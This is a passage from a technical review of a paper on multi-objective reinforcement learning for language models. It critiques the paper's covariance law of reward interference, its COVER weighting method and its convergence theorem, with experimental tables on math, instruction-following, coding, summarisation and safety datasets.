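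The derivation assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, but in a real network, responses share parameters. Lu and Jiang's more general theorem requires the update to point in a direction that raises the objective, which any small step that helps does by definition. They also show that clipping, as in PPO and GRPO, doesn't reverse an improvement if it removes a small enough part of the update.

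### Nine ways to set the weights

The experiments use six datasets. Two cover mathematics, and the others cover instruction following, coding, safety and summarisation. The nine algorithms ran on only two of them, MATH-500 (a set of 500 mathematics problems) and IFEval (the program-checked instruction benchmark).

Lu and Jiang used each algorithm, and their own method, COVER, to train three small Qwen models on MATH-500 with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. A response counts as clear if it has a marked final answer and either two list items or two words such as "first" and "then". The conciseness reward again depends on the average response length so far in the run.

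Of the 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in all 19. Interference occurred with all ten methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT, eight on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, and only equal weighting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Each method was run only once on each model, and the 19 include a run in which accuracy fell by 0.04 and the policy hardly changed. These runs used a simpler algorithm than GRPO, without clipping. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, again with just one on Qwen3.

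The next table shows how each algorithm sets its weights and gives its average IFEval results over three runs. Helpfulness is again the word count, capped at 150.

| Algorithm | How it balances the objectives | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Equal, fixed weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Dynamic | Changes reward weights using each objective's gradient | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
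| Lagrangian | Adds weight to objectives below a set target | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Tchebycheff | Adds weight to objectives far below their best result so far | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PAMA | Adapts MGDA's search to language-model rewards | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | Uses the shortest average gradient | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| GradNorm | Evens out gradient lengths, with more for slow learners | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
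| Nash-MTL | Finds a bargaining solution between gradients | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| FAMO | Evens out how fast the losses fall | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

Tchebycheff ended with one-token responses and PAMA with responses of the maximum length. Equal weighting did as well as most of the adaptive methods. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) claims that Dynamic, a method by Lu, Jiang and others, consistently beats fixed weights, but in these later tests it only matched equal weighting on both datasets. The comparison used one listed setting per algorithm, so better tuning might change the ranking.

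The conciseness scores can't be used to rank the algorithms, because they compare each answer with earlier answers from the same run. MGDA's answers nearly always reached 150 words but scored 0.96 because they were shorter than that run's earlier answers. Linear's answers were shorter on average than MGDA's but scored lower, at 0.90.

### Which reward lowers accuracy?

Accuracy could fall during a long run even without competing rewards. To check this, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each reward alone for 315 steps. The table gives averages over three runs.

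| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |

Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak when the model trained on accuracy alone and 0.141 when it trained on all three rewards, so most of the larger drop came from combining the rewards.

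The conciseness reward is the most likely cause. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity to 0.893, so these two goals seem to compete very little. Training on all three rewards made responses less than a quarter as long as those from the model trained on accuracy alone, which leaves little room for working through a problem. Training on accuracy and clarity without the conciseness reward would test this directly.

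The conciseness reward also has an unusual design. As responses get shorter, the running average falls, so later responses must be even shorter to earn the reward. The pressure to shorten therefore continues even after responses reach a sensible length. A reward for staying under a fixed limit might cause much less interference, in which case part of the result would be due to this design.

The same pattern appears in the other domains. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On the XSum summarisation dataset, as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054, while their faithfulness score rose from 0.155 to 0.794. The rise in faithfulness means little, because the rule only measures how much of a summary overlaps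 with the reference, and a few words likely to appear there can score well.

Since the gradient cosines on MATH-500 stayed mostly non-negative, a method that acts only on negative cosines would have had little to correct.

### Dependence on the base model

Accuracy also fell in three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Base dropped from a peak accuracy of 0.67 to 0.51, Llama3.1-8B-IFT from a starting accuracy of 0.50 to 0.38, and Ministral-8B-IFT from 0.74 to 0.51. Qwen3-8B-Base instead improved from 0.31 to 0.80 on MATH-500 and from 0.49 to 0.95 on a set of algebra problems. These results also come from single runs.

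Response length distinguishes most of the cases with interference from those without it. Qwen3-8B's answers shortened from about 1,900 tokens to about 650, while the other large models' answers ended at about 100. In the one Qwen3-1.7B run with interference, answers also shrank, to about 210 tokens. The Qwen3 models may have avoided interference because their answers stayed long enough to include reasoning, though this doesn't explain why they stayed that long.

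Whether the rewards interfere also depends on the task. Under the same three rewards, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base lost accuracy on MATH-500 but showed no interference on GSM8K's easier school problems, where it reached 0.848.

### How well did covariance predict the declines?

The table compares the share of training prompts with a negative covariance with what happened to each objective under equal weights.

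| Objective | Prompts with negative covariance | Start | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval helpfulness | 41.6% | about 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.36, after a peak of 0.50 |
| MBPP pass rate | 0.0% | 0.565 | 0.424 |
| XSum coverage | 1.9% | 0.241 | 0.054 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 0.0% | 0.080 | 0.848 |
| Safety data, helpfulness | 28.6% | 0.390 | 0.717 |
| Safety data, harmlessness | 43.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |

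Frequent negative covariance picked out the small decline in IFEval helpfulness but missed the three larger declines. It also flagged both objectives on the safety data, PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness nearly doubled and harmlessness stayed at its ceiling. (The harmlessness scorer detects toxic language, so it could hardly show whether the model complied with dangerous requests.)

Even the IFEval result is weaker than it looks. The law concerns the average covariance over all prompts, which was slightly positive (0.0003) for IFEval helpfulness, so it predicted a small rise. Measured helpfulness instead fell by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs.

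The size of the covariance was more useful. On GSM8K, it averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.009 after accuracy levelled off, which is consistent with the law.

Lu and Jiang's explanation for the misses, that the law covers only a single small step, can't be complete. If every update in a training run raised expected accuracy, accuracy could not fall over the run. So some effect the law omits must outweigh the positive covariance. The steps may be large enough for the terms in $\eta^2$ to matter, or an update for one prompt may worsen the answers to others through shared parameters.

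Overfitting could also explain the MATH-500 result, because the covariance comes from training prompts while the decline is in test accuracy. The dataset has 300 training problems and 100 test problems, so a run of 315 steps with 32 prompts per batch repeats each training problem about 34 times. A model that memorised short answers would keep a positive covariance on those problems and do worse on new ones. Accuracy-only training repeated the problems just as often, but its test accuracy fell much less, so repetition alone isn't enough to explain the decline. Repetition combined with pressure for short answers might be, and a plot of training accuracy would help to check this.

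### COVER: raising a weight when covariance is low

The February 2026 version of the paper proposed a weighting method called CTWA. The latest version replaces it with COVER (COVariance-floor Enforced Reweighting), which starts with equal weights and increases an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. After each policy update, it takes four steps:

1. For each sampled response, multiply the advantage by the ratio of the new policy's token probabilities to the old one's, leaving out tokens that clipping has excluded. Average over the response to get its effective weight in the update.
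2. Compute the covariance between each reward and these effective weights within each prompt's group, and average it over the batch.
3. Smooth the result with a moving average, $\bar c_m$, which gives 10% weight to the newest batch.
4. Update the reward weight by

$$\lambda_m \leftarrow \lambda_m \exp\big(0.05\,\max(0,\;c_m^*-\bar c_m)\big),$$

where $c_m^*$ is the target for objective $m$.

If the covariance stays 0.25 below its target, the weight doubles about every 55 steps. Weights never go down, although an objective's share of the total can fall as other weights rise. COVER needs no separate gradients, so it adds almost no computation.

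In a single run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell 0.04 from its peak with COVER and 0.14 with equal weights. The drops were 0.04 and 0.20 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and 0.12 and 0.16 on Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT. The paper lists 0.15 as COVER's standard accuracy target, but averages over three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base show no benefit at that target.

| Accuracy target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
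|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

At a target of 0.40, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and made answers about 60% longer. The accuracy gain closed a little under half of the gap to accuracy-only training. The test has 100 problems, so the gain is about eight more correct answers, and the standard deviations over three runs are 0.042 and 0.033. The gain is probably real, but 0.40 was the best of several targets scored on the same test set.

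In single runs with GRPO, COVER only matched equal weighting on all three models, including the two Qwen2.5 models where accuracy fell. This is a serious limitation because developers would mostly want to add COVER to GRPO.

### Would a larger fixed weight do as well?

At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. A target of 0.40 may be almost impossible to reach. A reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so its covariance with normalised advantages can't exceed 0.5. Reaching 0.5 would require half the responses to every prompt to be correct and the other rewards to have no influence. In practice, COVER with a target of 0.40 is a schedule that steadily moves weight to accuracy.

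A developer could write such a schedule by hand, or give accuracy 74% of the weight from the start. Lu and Jiang did not test either option on MATH-500, so the experiment can't show that monitoring covariance contributed anything beyond the larger weight. Gradual change might help because the model can learn clarity and a shorter style before accuracy gets most of the weight. But a fixed weight could work better by preventing the early drop in length.

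On IFEval, COVER scored 0.714 for instruction following and 0.729 for helpfulness. Fixing each weight at its average under COVER gave 0.676 and 0.764. The COVER paper takes this as a sign that the timing of weight changes matters. But COVER did better on instruction following and worse on helpfulness, so it could equally be a different point on the same trade-off.

Moving more weight to helpfulness had a much larger effect. With fixed weights of 0.45 on helpfulness, 0.30 on instruction following and 0.25 on conciseness, helpfulness rose from 0.715 to 0.954, while instruction following fell from 0.693 to 0.626. If word count were a good measure of helpfulness, many developers would accept that trade-off.

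### Where COVER fails

On MBPP, where the pass rate declined gradually, COVER raised the pass-rate weight from 50% to 63%, and the final pass rate was 0.475 instead of 0.424. Conciseness fell from 0.864 to 0.720. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while COVER raised its weight only from 33% to 35%. The weight eventually reached 68%, but coverage finished at 0.053, about the same as with equal weights, and faithfulness was lower. The fever example shows why a late correction may not work. Once a policy has almost stopped producing good responses, there are few left for a larger weight to reinforce. Both results come from single runs.

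COVER also can't distinguish a declining objective from one that has finished improving, because the covariance is small in both cases. On the safety data, it raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, to about 71% of the total, although harmlessness had started at 0.999. This did no visible damage. SAW, He and colleagues' method, lowers the weight in the same situation, and either response can be wrong.

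The best target depends on the model. A target of 0.10 made no difference on the smaller model, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, final accuracy averaged 0.449 with that target and 0.299 with equal weights. A target of 0.40 worked best on the smaller model, but on Qwen2.5-7B-Base it gave an accuracy of 0.160 at step 210, compared with 0.307 for equal weights. Some of these runs collapsed, and the standard deviation over three runs was 0.212 for equal weights and 0.247 for a target of 0.20, so three runs are too few to choose a target reliably.

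### What the convergence analysis adds

Lu and Jiang use a second piece of theory to explain why some models interfere and others don't. It concerns the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which holds for the average combined score $V$ if

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla V\|^2 \ge \mu\,(V^*-V)$$

for some positive $\mu$, where $V^*$ is the best possible value. Training can then slow down only when it is close to the best combined score, so it can't get stuck at a poor one. Their theorem gives

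$$\mu=\frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\,s^*\,\gamma-2B\,\sigma_{\max}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the response with the highest combined score $s^*$, and no score exceeds $B$ in size. The term $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest factor by which a small parameter change can affect the model's outputs, and $\gamma$ measures how well the gradients from individual tokens reinforce one another. The theorem suggests that training will go well if the model already gives the best response a high probability and the token gradients don't cancel out.

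The theorem assumes there is a single best response, that no token's probability comes within $\epsilon$ of 1 before training is complete, and that all token gradients within a response point in broadly similar directions. The paper acknowledges that the last assumption is strong and depends on the model.

Taken together, the assumptions make $\mu$ negative. A response of $L$ tokens can have a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^L$, so $p/(1-p)$ is at most $1/(L\epsilon)$. For any realistic vocabulary, $\gamma$ is at most about $\epsilon\sqrt{L}\,\sigma_{\max}$. The first term in the brackets is therefore at most about $B\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt L$, which is always smaller than the second term, $2B\sigma_{\max}$. With a negative $\mu$, the inequality holds for any function, because its left side can't be negative, and it says nothing about convergence. (The proof also ends with a bound on the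 gradient's length, while the theorem concerns its square.)

The factors in the formula could still matter, but the experiments don't test them. Measuring the gradient terms would take too much compute for modern language models, so the paper has no values to compare between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Trying to improve the alignment of token gradients brought no clear gains. Another remedy, a penalty on large model outputs, made the policy collapse to random text at every strength tested, even when accuracy was the only reward.

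Even a valid proof of convergence would show only that the combined score reaches its maximum. With the wrong weights, that maximum can include a poor result on one objective, so the proof would not rule out interference.

### Evidence from other models

No outside group appears to have tested the covariance law or COVER yet. The closest evidence comes from training on several kinds of task, where each prompt has its own reward. In *CARE-RL* (2026), training Qwen3-4B only on mathematics raised its mathematics score from 53.5 to 61.7 and lowered its chat and instruction-following scores by about one point each. Training in stages also gradually lowered the instruction-following score, from 38.6 after the first stage to 36.9 after a chat stage and 36.7 after a mathematics stage. Qwen3 models can therefore get worse at one goal while training on another, although these losses are much smaller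 than those on MATH-500.

*One Step, One Lead* (2026) finds that consecutive updates from different domains can partly undo each other, which a one-step law can't capture. Its method controls training by comparing neighbouring steps. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method's average score across domains was 5.7% higher than that of the strongest alternative. It addresses interference between updates on different prompts, so it might not prevent a conciseness reward from shortening answers that have to be long to earn an accuracy reward.
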